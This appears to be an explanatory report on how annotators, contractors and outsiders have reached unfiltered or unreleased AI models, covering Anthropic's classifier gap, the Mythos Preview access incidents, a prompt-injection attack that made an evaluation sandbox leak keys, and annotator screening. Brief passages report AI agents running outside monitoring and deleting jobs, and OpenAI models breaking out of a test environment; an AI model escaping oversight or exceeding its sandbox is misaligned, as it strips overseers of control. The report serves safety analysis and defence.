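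That argument also applies to annotators. The accounts by The Next Web and ai.rud.is describe flags on separate transcripts, and neither mentions a search that grouped transcripts by person. If Anthropic did not run one, its review was weakest against the slow, repeated use that it considers most dangerous. Anthropic could still group the transcripts it has kept by person, if each has an annotator ID. This would also show how many people had biology conversations over several weeks, which is more relevant than the average length of a conversation.

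Anthropic is still probably right that nobody came close to a weapon. Very few people want to cause mass deaths, as thezvi notes, and fewer still could do the laboratory work. The models also continued to refuse many requests. There was no public information that the platforms lacked a classifier, so an attacker would have had little reason to take annotation work instead of trying to jailbreak the public product. These reasons support Anthropic's conclusion at least as well as the review does, but they apply less to someone who took the job for ordinary reasons and then noticed what the model would answer.

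### The revised risk rating

In its February report, published while the gap was still open, Anthropic rated the risk from known chemical and biological weapons (CB-1) as "very low", the lowest rating it uses for catastrophic risks. It now says that the risk in February was "low". Its separate rating for novel weapons remains "low", with what it calls substantial uncertainty.

Raising the risk rating for this period makes sense even though the company believes no harm occurred. A rating describes how likely harm was, given the safeguards in place, and the February rating took no account of the annotators.

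It is hard to tell how large the change is. thezvi knows of no strict definition of "very low", "low" or "medium", and thinks choosing between them is partly a matter of feel. Moving from one term to the next could mean that the estimated risk doubled or that it rose tenfold. thezvi still considers "low" reasonable for biological risk at present.

Anthropic also admits that the discovery suggests "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". That risk may matter more than the new rating, because it applies to every safeguard whose failure would go unnoticed. thezvi considers it the right thing to worry about and adds that such mistakes tend to last a long time and apply at enormous scale.

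Other incidents in the August report support that concern. Filters meant to keep certain transcripts of deceptive model behaviour out of the training data were set up wrongly, and nobody noticed for several generations of models. Anthropic also found, more than once, that training had exposed models' private reasoning to the grading process after it believed it had removed almost all sources of the problem. In another case, AI agents ran outside the company's monitoring on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Staff found out because one agent deleted many jobs.

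In each case a safeguard was absent or broken, and nothing flagged the problem. The deleted jobs caused visible damage, but an annotator who copied down a dangerous answer would have caused no damage that Anthropic could see. Any company's list of known failures is likely to underrepresent incidents of that kind.

### Reactions and outside checks

The first major coverage focused on other parts of the document. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) led with an unreleased model and the company's higher estimate of risk from its own systems. The Next Web argued that the filter gap was more serious than either. Two days after publication, iXBT put the 133 million exchanges in its headline.

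Specialist writers criticised the failure but gave Anthropic credit for disclosing it. The blog ai.rud.is called the gap "not a minor incident regardless of outcome", chiefly because the same flag had also suppressed the logs. It found the accounts of specific failures more useful than the risk ratings. thezvi had expected mistakes at least this bad and was surprised that Anthropic disclosed them. The document as a whole therefore left thezvi moderately more positive about the company, assuming it had not left out anything worse.

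Outsiders have had little chance to check the biological findings. Since 29 April 2026, Anthropic's policy has allowed its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the company's board, to request an external review of a risk report. The Trust had not requested one when the August report came out. thezvi thinks it should at least request one next time.

METR has since reviewed the report's chapter on AI systems that act against their developers' intentions, but not the one on biological weapons, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers call their work relatively lightweight and based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. Anthropic also had Claude check a draft against internal records,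 but that check also concerned the misalignment chapter.

An outside reviewer of the biological chapter could settle the main questions without seeing dangerous answers. Anthropic could share the catch rate on known red-teaming transcripts, the source of the 30 transcripts that staff read, and the number of annotators who returned to biology over several weeks without exposing hazardous detail.

### Whether other developers have checked

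Anthropic says it discloses such failures partly so that other developers will look for the same gaps. The day after Anthropic's disclosure, The Next Web wrote that no rival had published anything comparable about its own safeguards. A company couldn't search for such gaps in a day, so this shows only that no rival had published a comparable account before Anthropic did.

One developer's disclosure has led another to check its own tests before. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI revealed that several of its models had broken out of a test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, this prompted the company to search its own hacking tests for similar incidents. Nine days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic published the first three it found and encouraged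 other developers to review their own tests. Without OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic might have taken much longer to find the incidents.

The lack of similar reports about annotation platforms is weak evidence that other companies' filters work. Anthropic also had nothing to report for eleven months, because the flag had removed the records that would have alerted it. A developer can run a basic check in minutes. An engineer logs in as an ordinary annotator, sends a harmless test prompt that the classifier is set to block, and sees whether the system stops the exchange and whether an alert reaches a reviewer.

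## How have contractors and outsiders reached models they were not assigned?

The annotators on Anthropic's unfiltered platforms used models the company had given them. In other incidents since 2024, testers shared their access with strangers, contractors used models outside their work, and hackers broke into data vendors.

Some of these incidents exposed only trade secrets, such as instructions to annotators on what makes a good answer. These could help a competitor but wouldn't help anyone build a weapon. Other incidents let people use an unreleased model without permission, which is capability leakage even if they did nothing harmful with it.

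### Sora's testers and Scale AI's open documents

In November 2024, a group of artists testing OpenAI's unreleased video generator, Sora, put up a web page on Hugging Face where anyone could make videos through the testers' access. In an open letter posted with it, they accused OpenAI of using artists for unpaid testing and publicity. OpenAI suspended early access for all the testers after about three hours. It said taking part was voluntary and nobody had to give feedback.

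Visitors to the page needed no account because their requests used the testers' credentials. OpenAI found out quickly because the group wanted publicity, but testers who shared the same access with a few friends might have gone unnoticed for months. The danger was limited, since Sora could produce misleading footage but not advice on weapons, and OpenAI released it to the public the following month.

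The next case involved documents rather than a model. Business Insider found in June 2025 that Scale AI, one of the largest data vendors, had left thousands of pages of project files in Google Docs that anyone with the link could read. The files covered work for Google, Meta and xAI. Some were marked "confidential", including instructions for improving Google's chatbot Bard. Others listed contractors' private email addresses and named people Scale suspected of cheating. Contractors said the company routinely used open documents, but it is unclear how long these had been open or who else had read them. Scale said it was investigating and turned off public sharing.

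These files showed which weaknesses developers were trying to fix, though reading them did not let anyone talk to a model. The contact details could have helped someone bribe or deceive an annotator. Outsiders could also edit some of the files, so they could have changed the instructions annotators were following.

### The Mercor breach

In March 2026, hackers stole a large amount of data from Mercor, the vendor that recruited Katya. The attack began with LiteLLM, an open-source library that connects programs to AI services, which Mercor used. According to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026), a group known as TeamPCP obtained a LiteLLM maintainer's credentials. On 27 March, the group published two versions of the library with malicious code that collected passwords and keys. They were available for only about 40 minutes, but Mercor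 said it was "one of thousands of companies" affected.

According to court filings and the hackers' own claims, the stolen data totals about four terabytes, including 939 gigabytes of source code, a 211-gigabyte user database, and roughly three terabytes of video interviews and identity documents. It may include the names and Social Security numbers of more than 40,000 contractors and customers. Another hacking group, Lapsus$, claimed responsibility and began auctioning the data. Security researchers believe the two groups are working together.

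Meta suspended its work with Mercor indefinitely. According to The Next Web, which drew on reporting by Wired, Meta was alarmed less by the personal data than by what the files might reveal about how AI developers select data, instruct annotators and train models. Meta made no public statement. OpenAI investigated but kept its Mercor projects running, and Anthropic had not commented publicly by 4 April. At that point the developers were still trying to find out whether their training methods had leaked.

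The interview recordings and identity documents could also help a criminal get access to models by posing as the contractor they came from. Nobody has reported such a case.

### Mythos Preview and the private forum

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but withheld it from general release because it was so good at hacking. In tests, the model found thousands of previously unknown security flaws. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked it to look for flaws overnight and had working attack code by morning. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, the company gave the model to large technology firms and about 40 other organisations so they could fix their own systems first.

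Members of a private Discord chat group that gathers information about unreleased AI models began using Mythos Preview the same day. Bloomberg reported this on 21 April, after the group gave it screenshots and a live demonstration. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026), which relies on Bloomberg's reporting, one member worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models, and the group combined this person's credentials with details from the Mercor breach to find Mythos Preview. If that is right, outsiders used information from the breach within eleven days of the attack on LiteLLM.

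Accounts of the method differ slightly. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* (2026) gives more weight to guesswork. The group knew how Anthropic usually writes its models' web addresses and apparently guessed the new one, while the contractor's employee "appears to have been involved, at least in part". Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos*, credits both the member's access and leaked information about Anthropic's practices. In all these accounts, someone inside the vendor's environment seems to have needed only the address to open a restricted model.

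Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a vendor's environment and had no evidence that the activity had spread further or affected its own systems. Bloomberg's source claimed that the group could also use other unreleased Anthropic models. Anthropic did not confirm this, but both statements could be true because the vendor's environment may have offered several models. The group reportedly still had access when Bloomberg published its story.

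The same source said the group had not used the model for hacking. The Next Web reports that the members said they were curious, while SiliconANGLE reports that they avoided offensive tasks to avoid detection. The second explanation is less reassuring, because people who hold back only for fear of being caught might stop doing so once they thought nobody was watching.

David Lindner, the chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak "was bound to happen". He reasoned that thousands of people probably had access through the companies in Project Glasswing. If each of n people has the same independent chance p of sharing access, the chance that at least one does is:

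P(at least one leak) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If each of 3,000 people has a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking, the chance of at least one leak is 95%. If each has a one-in-ten-thousand chance, it is 26%. For the roughly 50,000 people on Anthropic's feedback platforms, even that lower rate gives a chance of more than 99%. Nobody knows the true rate, so Lindner's claim is plausible but unproven. The reported leak also came through a contractor evaluating the model, not through the companies Lindner was counting.

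Lindner said that if a random forum could get in, China already had. The forum case is weak evidence for this, because the group had help from someone with a working login. A foreign intelligence service could also recruit a contractor, but nothing in the case indicates that one did.

### The contractors with an API key

Anthropic's August risk report describes how vendor contractors used models, including Mythos Preview, outside their assigned work. According to ai.rud.is, the contractors exploited a flaw in a data collection platform to get an API key, a code that lets a program send requests to a model. The Next Web reports that only a few contractors were involved and that the route stayed open for several weeks. Mythos Preview was available through it for about two of those weeks, without classifiers that block biological requests.

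Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip in April 2026, contained the access within 90 minutes, and closed the route the same day. The contractors worked through the vendor's environment, not the system that serves Anthropic's customers, and did not take model weights or reach customer data. Neither The Next Web nor ai.rud.is connects these contractors with the Discord group, so details in one account cannot be assumed to apply to the other.

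Anthropic responded quickly once it knew, but it found out late. Even if "several weeks" means only three, the route was open for more than 300 times as long as Anthropic needed to contain it. An alert on the first day would have prevented nearly all of the contractors' time with the models, while faster containment would have barely reduced it.

A key also allows much heavier use than a feedback platform, where annotators work through screens designed for a particular task. This matters for distillation, thezvi's main worry about the incident. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic considers a distillation attack successful if someone collects roughly 10,000 or more transcripts and a model trained on them improves on tests of coding, hacking or biology.

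Collecting 10,000 transcripts in two weeks means collecting about one every two minutes, day and night. A simple program with an API key could do that, but a few people typing by hand could hardly keep up.

Anthropic reviewed the logs and considers the risk low. The logs should be good evidence about distillation, because thousands of automated requests would stand out, but they are weaker evidence about dangerous advice, since a contractor might need only a few well-disguised questions. Anthropic could make its conclusion easier to check by publishing how many requests the contractors sent and how many concerned biology.

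### The attack on an evaluation sandbox

Some criminals have deliberately gone after unreleased models. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), which covers misuse the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, describes a Russian-speaking hacker or group it calls GTG-50020. This attacker had earlier broken into hotel booking and financial technology companies. After taking about 26 gigabytes of data from one victim, it tried to get between $1.5 million and $2.5 million through extortion or a sale.

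The attacker then targeted an AI vendor whose automated sandbox, an isolated environment for running tests, held keys to models from several developers. The attacker inserted malicious instructions into the sandbox, which caused it to release those keys. The attacker went on to attack about thirty AI companies in roughly four days, using similar techniques.

The attacker's stated goal was to access a pre-release Claude model. It tried more than a dozen routes, and all of them failed. Anthropic stresses that the keys belonged to customers and that the attacker never got into Anthropic's own systems.

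There is no sign that anyone at the vendor helped. The case is still relevant to annotators because it shows that thieves want pre-release models and see the companies around a developer as a way to reach them. Anthropic has seen other groups look for restricted models through vendors, evaluators and trusted access programmes. It also describes brokers passing stolen keys to resellers of cheap AI access. An annotator willing to sell a login might therefore find a buyer in an ordinary reseller, without having to find a terrorist, and would have no control over who used it next.

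Stolen keys have already helped criminals attack other targets. GTG-50020 switched to its victim's keys and kept trying to break into that vendor and unrelated organisations. In another case in the September report, suspected affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters used one stolen key for about three weeks and broke into a French retail chain, among other targets. A stolen key lets attackers run their operations at the owner's expense and makes the activity look like the owner's. Anthropic found no use of Mythos-class models in these operations, so these cases don't show how much more damage an attacker could do with such a model.

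### Trade secrets and dangerous capability

| Incident | Confidential material exposed | Unreleased model reached | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sora testers, November 2024 | None reported | Sora, for about three hours | The testers announced it |
| Scale AI, June 2025 | Project instructions and contractors' details | None | Journalists found the files |
| Mercor, March 2026 | Source code, identity documents and possibly training methods | None directly | Mercor confirmed it, and hackers put the data up for sale |
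| Discord group, April 2026 | None reported | Mythos Preview, for at least two weeks | Bloomberg reported it |
| API key, April 2026 | None reported | Mythos Preview, for about two weeks | An outsider tipped off Anthropic |
| Evaluation sandbox, reported September 2026 | Customers' keys | None, though the attacker tried | Anthropic's investigators found it |

Of the six cases, the two most serious for public safety are those of the Discord group and the contractors with the API key. Both groups could use one of the strongest hacking models in existence, though neither is known to have taken any confidential documents. The Mercor breach affected the most people and led to a lawsuit within days, but the stolen files alone did not let anyone use a dangerous model.

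Developers may not treat leaks of trade secrets and leaks of dangerous capabilities as equally serious. Meta paused work with a major vendor because Meta's training methods might have reached competitors, which would have cost it money. A leak of dangerous capabilities could mainly hurt people outside the company, so a developer has less commercial reason to react as strongly. One pause is too little evidence to say how developers would behave, but a vendor's clients might well push harder to protect trade secrets than to limit what annotators can ask a model.

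Protecting secrets still helps to protect models. The format of a web address, though of little use to a competitor, can be the last thing someone with a contractor's login needs to reach a model, as SiliconANGLE's account of the Discord group suggests.

None of the six incidents is known to have led to a biological or chemical weapon, or to an attack using an unreleased model. For the Discord group, the evidence for this comes mostly from Bloomberg's source. Anthropic found no malicious hacking with its Fable or Mythos models in the operations it investigated up to August 2026. The only misuse case in the September report that involved one of these models was an illicit distillation, which Anthropic does not attribute to contractors in its summary.

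That is moderately good evidence about hacking, because victims often notice a break-in and investigators can trace it. It is much weaker evidence about biology, where misuse may leave no outward sign. Anthropic also chose the cases in its report because they were notable or new, so they are not a count of all misuse.

### Shared vendors and late discovery

Vendors that serve several developers are attractive targets because an attacker who breaks into one may get material from all its clients, including any with excellent security of their own. Scale's open files covered three AI companies, Mercor has worked for at least four, and the evaluation sandbox held keys from multiple providers. In the Discord case, information stolen from one vendor reportedly helped people find a model through a contractor's environment, so a developer can't contain a breach just by ending its work with the vendor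 that suffered it.

Credentials were the weak point whenever someone reached an unreleased model. The Sora testers shared theirs with the public, the Discord group reportedly used a member's, and the contractors obtained a key that was never meant for them. Checking only whether a credential is valid would not catch any of these cases. A developer would also have to check who was using the credential, from where, and for which model.

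Outsiders revealed most of the incidents. The Sora testers wanted attention, the Discord group gave a journalist a demonstration, and somebody tipped off Anthropic about the API key. An annotator who asked a few dangerous questions, or sold a login to one careful buyer, would have strong reason to stay silent. The known incidents therefore probably overrepresent people who were curious, aggrieved or boastful, and are a poor guide to how often someone with worse intentions has succeeded.

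## How are annotators screened, and whom would the screening stop?

The contractors who got hold of an API key in April 2026 already worked for Anthropic's data vendors, so they had presumably passed whatever checks those vendors ran. Vendors mainly check whether an applicant is a real person, lives in the right country and can do the work. Hardly any of the known checks would reveal that someone wanted help with a weapon.

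### What vendors check

Scale AI's annotation platform, Outlier, verifies identity mostly by software. AlgorithmWatch, a European group that studies automated systems, reports in its investigation *Scams and Shadow Workers* that applicants enter a name, address and phone number and confirm the number through a link. Once they have also uploaded photo ID, provided tax details and set up payment, usually through PayPal, the account is "ready to task".

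These checks resemble the ones a bank runs on new customers. Outlier also looks for signs of logins from the wrong country and blocks commercial VPNs, which hide a user's location. It has a financial reason to check location, because it pays according to local wages, and the same work earns much more in Canada than in Kenya.

AlgorithmWatch asked Outlier whether it could be certain that the people who sign up are the ones who do the tasks. Outlier did not answer directly, but said that every contributor must pass identity verification before getting work and that it watches for suspicious behaviour in real time.

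Mercor requires more of its annotators, at least on some projects. Katya, the former journalist, was interviewed on camera by an AI and had to accept a background check and monitoring software. Mercor began as a jobs site that used AI interviews to match overseas engineers with technology companies. Since the interviews were originally a way to find capable workers, there is little reason to expect them to identify dangerous ones.

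Specialist projects also require proof of expertise. Scale AI advertises a pool of more than 700,000 graduates, and clients pay extra for expertise, so vendors have good reason to check it. But a test of chemistry knowledge is counterproductive as a security measure, because the applicants who pass are those best able to use a dangerous answer.

| Check | What a pass shows | Who could still get through |
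|---|---|---|
| Photo ID and tax number | A real person has these details | Someone using another person's details |
| Phone number and login location | Somebody has a local number and a connection that looks local | Someone with a local helper and the right software |
| CV and qualifications | The applicant's history looks plausible | A qualified person with bad intentions |
| Skill test or interview | Whoever took it can do the work | A good worker with bad intentions, or a stand-in |
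| Criminal record | The search found no conviction under that name | A first offender, or someone using a false name |
| Monitoring at work | The work looks normal | Someone whose dangerous questions fit the task |

### Anthropic's finding about its vendors

Anthropic relied entirely on vendors to vet the roughly 50,000 people on its unfiltered feedback platforms. In a passage that The Next Web quotes, the company concedes that screening at many vendors was not "capable of stopping even CB-1 threat actors".

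CB-1 covers chemical and biological weapons that are already known. As thezvi explains, Anthropic assumes that AI makes little difference to well-resourced groups in this category because they could already make such weapons. A CB-1 threat actor is therefore someone with limited money and skill. Many vendors could not have stopped even an actor like this, who is easier to stop than an intelligence service with forged papers and trained agents.

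thezvi mostly rejects this distinction, because making a weapon much easier to build still matters when a group could have built it anyway. If so, vendors would also need to worry about better-funded applicants, whom they would be even less likely to catch.

Anthropic thinks a threat actor could probably have been hired as a red-teamer before April 2026, judging by what the vendors could have prevented, but it did not find that such a person had applied. The Next Web doesn't name the weak vendors or give their share of the workforce, so they could have supplied a small minority of the annotators or nearly all of them. The April cut-off implies that hiring or access became stricter then, but the article describes no new checks on applicants.

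### Rented and sold accounts

Identity checks at sign-up do little if someone else later uses the account. AlgorithmWatch found people buying, selling and renting annotation accounts in Facebook and WhatsApp groups. Outlier accounts came up most often, but traders also offered accounts at CrowdGen, Echolabs and Prolific. Some owners sell their accounts outright, while others keep them, let a "tasker" in a poorer country do the work, and split the pay.

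The reporters, Michael Bird and Nathan Schepers, posed as a Spanish resident called Bartolome and joined a WhatsApp group of about 1,000 members. "Felix", who had a Kenyan phone number, asked for Bartolome's address and phone number to open an Outlier account. Felix applied through a residential proxy, a service that routes traffic through a home internet connection and is harder to spot than a VPN. Outlier sent a text message to Bartolome's phone and then asked for photo ID, and the reporters stopped there. Felix claimed to prepare ten false accounts a day.

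They were less successful as buyers. "Rehan" asked $70 for an account that supposedly earned $35 an hour. After they paid, he asked for $30 for a "fraud extension" and then another $50, and he never handed over the login. A would-be attacker could easily lose money the same way.

The reporters then posed as the owner of an account and offered taskers 40% of its earnings. They spoke to six interested people, all from Kenya, who said they could get around Outlier's location checks with residential proxies. "Victor" said he did tasks in maths, chemistry and biology, and showed a Canadian account he had used the week before. He said its owner gave him half the money. "Jonathan" sent project names, dates and the address of his Italian proxy. "Mugo" offered a team of taskers but complained that Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts and that he couldn't work out how it had detected them.

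This is good evidence that some annotators work under other people's names, but much weaker evidence of how many do, because traders have reason to exaggerate and the reporters never got into an account themselves. Business Insider's *AI training is booming* identified at least 100 Facebook groups offering real or fake accounts, about 40 of which have since come down for breaking Facebook's rules. Scale AI's internal records show that it has fought this kind of fraud and restricted users from some countries. Mugo's losses suggest that these efforts have some effect. So does the report of an American student in Germany, who told AlgorithmWatch that Outlier had begun banning far more people.

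The people trading accounts in these investigations were trying to earn money, not obtain weapons. In other kinds of gig work, relatives may take turns on one account, so some people who break the rule probably don't consider it fraud. But a seller has no reason to ask what a buyer wants the account for, and someone who would fail a background check could work under the name of someone who had passed one.

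Buying an account would still be an unreliable way to reach a particular model, because the buyer gets whatever project the account is on. Victor's Canadian account had no tasks that week. None of the reporting shows that a traded account gave access to an unreleased model or to one without a classifier.

### North Korea's remote workers

North Korea has spent years placing workers in remote jobs under false names. The known cases mostly involve software development, and the reporting below describes no North Korean annotators. But these workers have passed the kinds of checks that vendors rely on, at companies with more reason than most to vet new hires carefully.

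The Week's *North Korea's army of fake IT workers* describes how applicants set up false LinkedIn profiles and claim to live in countries such as Italy, Japan or the United States, although most are in Russia or China. They back this up with fake email, payment and job-site accounts. American accomplices provide addresses where employers can send laptops. According to Okta's *How AI services power the DPRK's IT contracting scams* (2025), the accomplices probably redirect these laptops to "laptop farms" in Western countries. A worker can then operate the laptop from abroad while the employer sees the expected device in the expected location.

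False identities are easy to buy. CryptoSlate's *ZachXBT exposes North Korean IT workers operating 30 fake identities* reports on data from a device belonging to one member of a five-person team. The team ran about 30 identities and had bought Social Security numbers, phone numbers, and accounts on LinkedIn and the freelancing site Upwork. Anthropic recruited some of its red-teamers through Upwork in 2022, though nothing connects those red-teamers with this scheme.

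Real people lend their identities too. Flare's *Inside the North Korean Infiltrator Threat* found that North Korean IT workers recruit Western collaborators, mainly through LinkedIn and GitHub, and that some of these collaborators don't know who they are helping. Heiner's *From North Korean IT Workers to IT Recruiters* also describes a shift towards recruiting outsiders and taking over their accounts on freelance platforms. Felix approached Bartolome in much the same way. An ID check is weak against this method because the document is genuine and its owner is cooperating.

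Skill tests are no better a defence. Okta found that the helpers use AI to test job applications and improve their odds of passing automated checks. Many of the workers are excellent once hired. When Google's threat intelligence team warned one employer about a suspected North Korean employee, the employer replied, "You guys better be right, because that is my best guy," according to Axios' *How North Korea's IT army is hacking the global job market* (2025).

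The scheme exists mainly to raise money for a government under sanctions. Okta notes that US agencies have found only a few cases of workers using their access for espionage or extortion. North Korea also has its own weapons programmes, so by Anthropic's reasoning it would gain little from a model's help with known chemical weapons. An unreleased hacking model would probably interest it more.

Group-IB, a security company, warns that paying such a worker could breach UN, US and British sanctions even if the employer did not know. Vendors might therefore invest in better identity checks even if they don't care about capability leakage, but those checks would not stop a malicious applicant who used their own name.

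### Clean records and changing motives

Criminal record checks are worth having because they probably keep out some people with a history of violence or fraud. But someone preparing a first attack may have no convictions, and a careful attacker would send somebody with a clean record. A vendor that recruits in dozens of countries will also struggle to search all the relevant records.

A check done only at hiring would also miss people who become a risk afterward. An annotator might join for the money, discover months later what the model will answer, and then be tempted to sell the answers or the login. Debt, a grievance against the vendor or a new political conviction could have the same effect.

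The contractor who told Cox about deliberately picking the worst answers had trained models for various AI companies and felt guilty about the work when it began. At other times the contractor chose at random, but doubted that it made much difference because hundreds of other people were rating prompts. Hostile ratings can also damage a model's safety training, because developers use annotators' choices to teach the model which answers to give and which requests to refuse.

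An interviewer would have been unlikely to find this out in advance. The contractor admitted it to a journalist on condition of anonymity, and there is no sign that an employer noticed.

### What vendors do police

Vendors watch closely for annotators who use AI to do their work. One contractor on an OpenAI project told Cox that using AI was "pretty much the one thing that will get you kicked off ASAP", and that vendors had caught "tons" of people in a group of thousands. Another contractor, who had used AI for "a little boost", showed Cox an apparent termination letter that cited problems with the "authenticity" of the work.

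Under their instructions, reviewers may not use detection software such as GPTZero, because it is unreliable, and may not use AI themselves, even for grammar or translation. They must judge the overall pattern of someone's work rather than rely on one clue, and they must not tell annotators what made them suspicious, since that would help people hide their AI use. Reviewers post doubtful examples in Slack channels and ask colleagues whether AI wrote them. One contractor says the answer is usually yes.

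Much the same method could help prevent leakage. A reviewer who already reads an annotator's work over several weeks could notice if the person keeps returning to pathogens in a project about cooking. A sudden change in writing style or working hours might mean that someone else has taken over the account. Vendors wouldn't have to build a system from scratch, but they would need to give reviewers different instructions and probably a way to report concerns to the developer.

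Vendors currently have a stronger incentive to catch annotators who use AI to write their feedback than annotators who might misuse a dangerous answer. Machine-written feedback makes the vendor's product worse, and a client who notices may switch vendors. An annotator who does excellent work and remembers a dangerous answer doesn't hurt the vendor's business unless the misuse later becomes public.

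### Why rare attackers are hard to find

When almost every applicant is honest, even a good check would flag mostly honest people. Suppose that 50,000 people apply for annotation work and five are malicious. A check that catches 80% of the malicious applicants and wrongly flags 1% of the others would flag four malicious applicants and about 500 honest ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
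| Malicious | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Honest | about 500 | about 49,495 | 49,995 |
| Total | about 504 | about 49,496 | 50,000 |

The check catches four of the five, but the chance that a flagged person is malicious is still tiny:

P(malicious, given a flag) = 4 / (4 + 500) ≈ 0.8%

A vendor that rejected everyone with a flag would turn away about 125 honest people for each malicious one. Investigating each case for two hours instead would take about 1,000 hours, or half a year for one full-time investigator. A company with billions in revenue could afford that, but the investigator would need some way to tell the four malicious people from the 500 honest ones, and might well become less careful after a hundred innocent cases in a row.

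If the check has an independent 80% chance of catching each of five malicious applicants, one would get through on average. The chance of catching all five is 0.8 to the fifth power, or 33%, so at least one would get in about two times out of three. No vendor has published a catch rate for its screening, and 80% is probably too high for a check that consists of an ID upload and a criminal record search.

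The check produces far fewer false flags when it covers a smaller group. Suppose only 500 of the applicants want jobs that involve dangerous biology, and all five malicious people are among them because they want that access. The same check would again catch four, but it would flag only about five honest people. Nearly half the flags would then be correct, and an investigator could spend days on each one. This favours strict screening for the few jobs with dangerous access over moderate screening for everybody, as long as people in the other jobs can't get the same answers, which was not the case on Anthropic's unfiltered platforms.

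### Stricter vetting for pathogens and powerful models

The United States vets people much more carefully before they handle dangerous pathogens. Federal rules require a security risk assessment for anyone with access to "select agents", a list of pathogens and toxins that includes anthrax and the Ebola virus. Applicants give fingerprints and personal details to the FBI, which searches criminal, immigration and terrorism records. The law bars several groups, including people convicted of serious crimes, fugitives, unlawful drug users and people whom the authorities reasonably suspect of involvement in terrorism. Approval lasts at most three years.

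For the most dangerous agents, the laboratory must also assess a person's suitability before granting access and keep assessing it afterwards, and colleagues must report worrying behaviour. These checks can detect changes in motive that a database search cannot, but they depend on people seeing one another at work. Annotators mostly work alone at home, and their supervisors may know them only as a name in a Slack channel.

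The 2001 anthrax letters, which killed five people, show why the continuing assessment matters. The US Justice Department concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, an Army scientist whose job included working with anthrax. Ivins died before trial, and a National Academy of Sciences panel later found that the scientific evidence alone could not prove where the anthrax came from. If the department was right, the attacker had more expertise and more legitimate access than almost anyone, and a check for past convictions would not have flagged him.

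AI developers' trusted-access programmes rely more on institutions. Anthropic grants exemptions from its biological classifiers through organisations it has already vetted. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic invites users of Mythos 5 through Project Glasswing.

This is a considerable advantage over vetting strangers one at a time. A pharmaceutical company has usually met its scientists, knows their work and would suffer if one of them misused a model, whereas a data vendor may have only just hired an annotator. Anthropic's figures for biology count people with exemptions but not applicants it refused, so they don't show how selective the programme is. The Discord group's use of Mythos Preview is also a reason not to rely too much on an invitation list.

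Anthropic uses even tighter controls to protect its model weights. According to ai.rud.is, these include two-person approval for access, hardware security keys, restrictions on which devices staff can use, and hourly logins for privileged cloud accounts. None of these controls requires judging a person's character. A hardware key would also make it harder to rent out an annotation account, because the tasker in Nairobi would need the key itself, though a determined group might get around this with a setup like a laptop farm.

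Anthropic designed these protections to stop criminals, hacktivists and corporate spies, but explicitly excludes sophisticated insiders and the most capable nation-state attackers. If the company doesn't claim to stop such people from stealing its most valuable files, a data vendor with an automated sign-up page is unlikely to stop them from getting a job.

### Costs to workers

Stricter screening would require annotators to give more personal data to companies that have not always protected it, as the Mercor breach showed. A leak of fingerprints would be worse than a leak of identity documents, because fingerprints can't be replaced. A vendor could reduce the risk by deleting documents after verifying them, or by having a specialist company confirm identities without passing on the files.

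Excluding people by nationality is cheap for a vendor but unfair to nearly everyone it affects, and it encourages the account trade. Scale AI's annotation platform Remotasks closed its Kenyan operation in March 2024. AlgorithmWatch thinks this may explain why so many of the taskers it met were Kenyan, since the closure left experienced workers with no legitimate way to continue. If so, the ban replaced people whose identities the company could check with people it knew only under false names.

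Khawam and Schnabel (2026) argue in *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* that US laboratories should vet researchers according to risk instead of shutting out foreign nationals, to protect national security and still hire the best people. Annotators are far more numerous than researchers and are paid less, so a developer would be less willing to spend thousands of dollars investigating each one. But vetting by risk would still suit annotators fairly well if developers used the expensive checks only for jobs with dangerous access.

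Annotators also need a way to challenge mistakes. Kenyan workers told AFP that Remotasks had suddenly cut them off without paying what it owed them. Its parent company replied that it had closed accounts for breaking internal rules and had paid for all completed work. Such a dispute is hard to settle for an outsider, or for a worker who gets no explanation and can't appeal. People who fail the FBI's pathogen assessment can ask for a review. An annotation vendor that wrongly flagged 500 people would need a similar process. Otherwise it would take away their income based on flags that are wrong more than 99% of the time.

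Delay may be the hardest part of screening to fit into the way vendors now work. Katya's first project paused so soon after she started that a three-week check would have taken longer than the job. Vendors could screen people once and let them move between sensitive projects, as long as the check was repeated from time to time. They would also have to decide who pays annotators during the wait, because a chemist with other offers won't wait three weeks without pay, and someone who badly needs the money can't afford to.

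## How much dangerous help could an annotator take away?

The harm an annotator could do depends on uplift, meaning how much better someone does at a harmful task with the model than with the other resources they have. A dangerous answer gives no uplift to someone who could have found it in a library, so any estimate of uplift depends on what the annotator would have used instead of the model.

Compared with a person who has only the internet, an annotator gains everything the model can do. The annotator's advantage over a public user of the same model is limited to the help that safeguards would have blocked, plus any abilities of a version not yet released. Anyone can download an open-weight model and modify its weights, including by training away its refusals. An annotator's advantage over someone using such a model is only the difference in ability between the two models, and it ends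 when an open model catches up.

The trials described below all compare people who have a model with people who have only the internet, so they measure the full benefit of having a model. An annotator gains less than that over someone who already has a chatbot of similar ability.

Uplift can also look larger or smaller depending on whether researchers report it as a ratio or a difference. If a model raises someone's chance of success from one in a million to two in a million, the ratio is 2, which sounds alarming, but the difference is only one in a million.

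### The links between access and harm

Several things have to go right for an attacker before a model's answer hurts anyone, and annotator access affects only some of them.

| Link | What annotator access changes |
|---|---|
| Intent | Little, though an annotator might be tempted after seeing what the model will answer |
| Access to a capable model | A lot, if the model is unreleased or has fewer safeguards |
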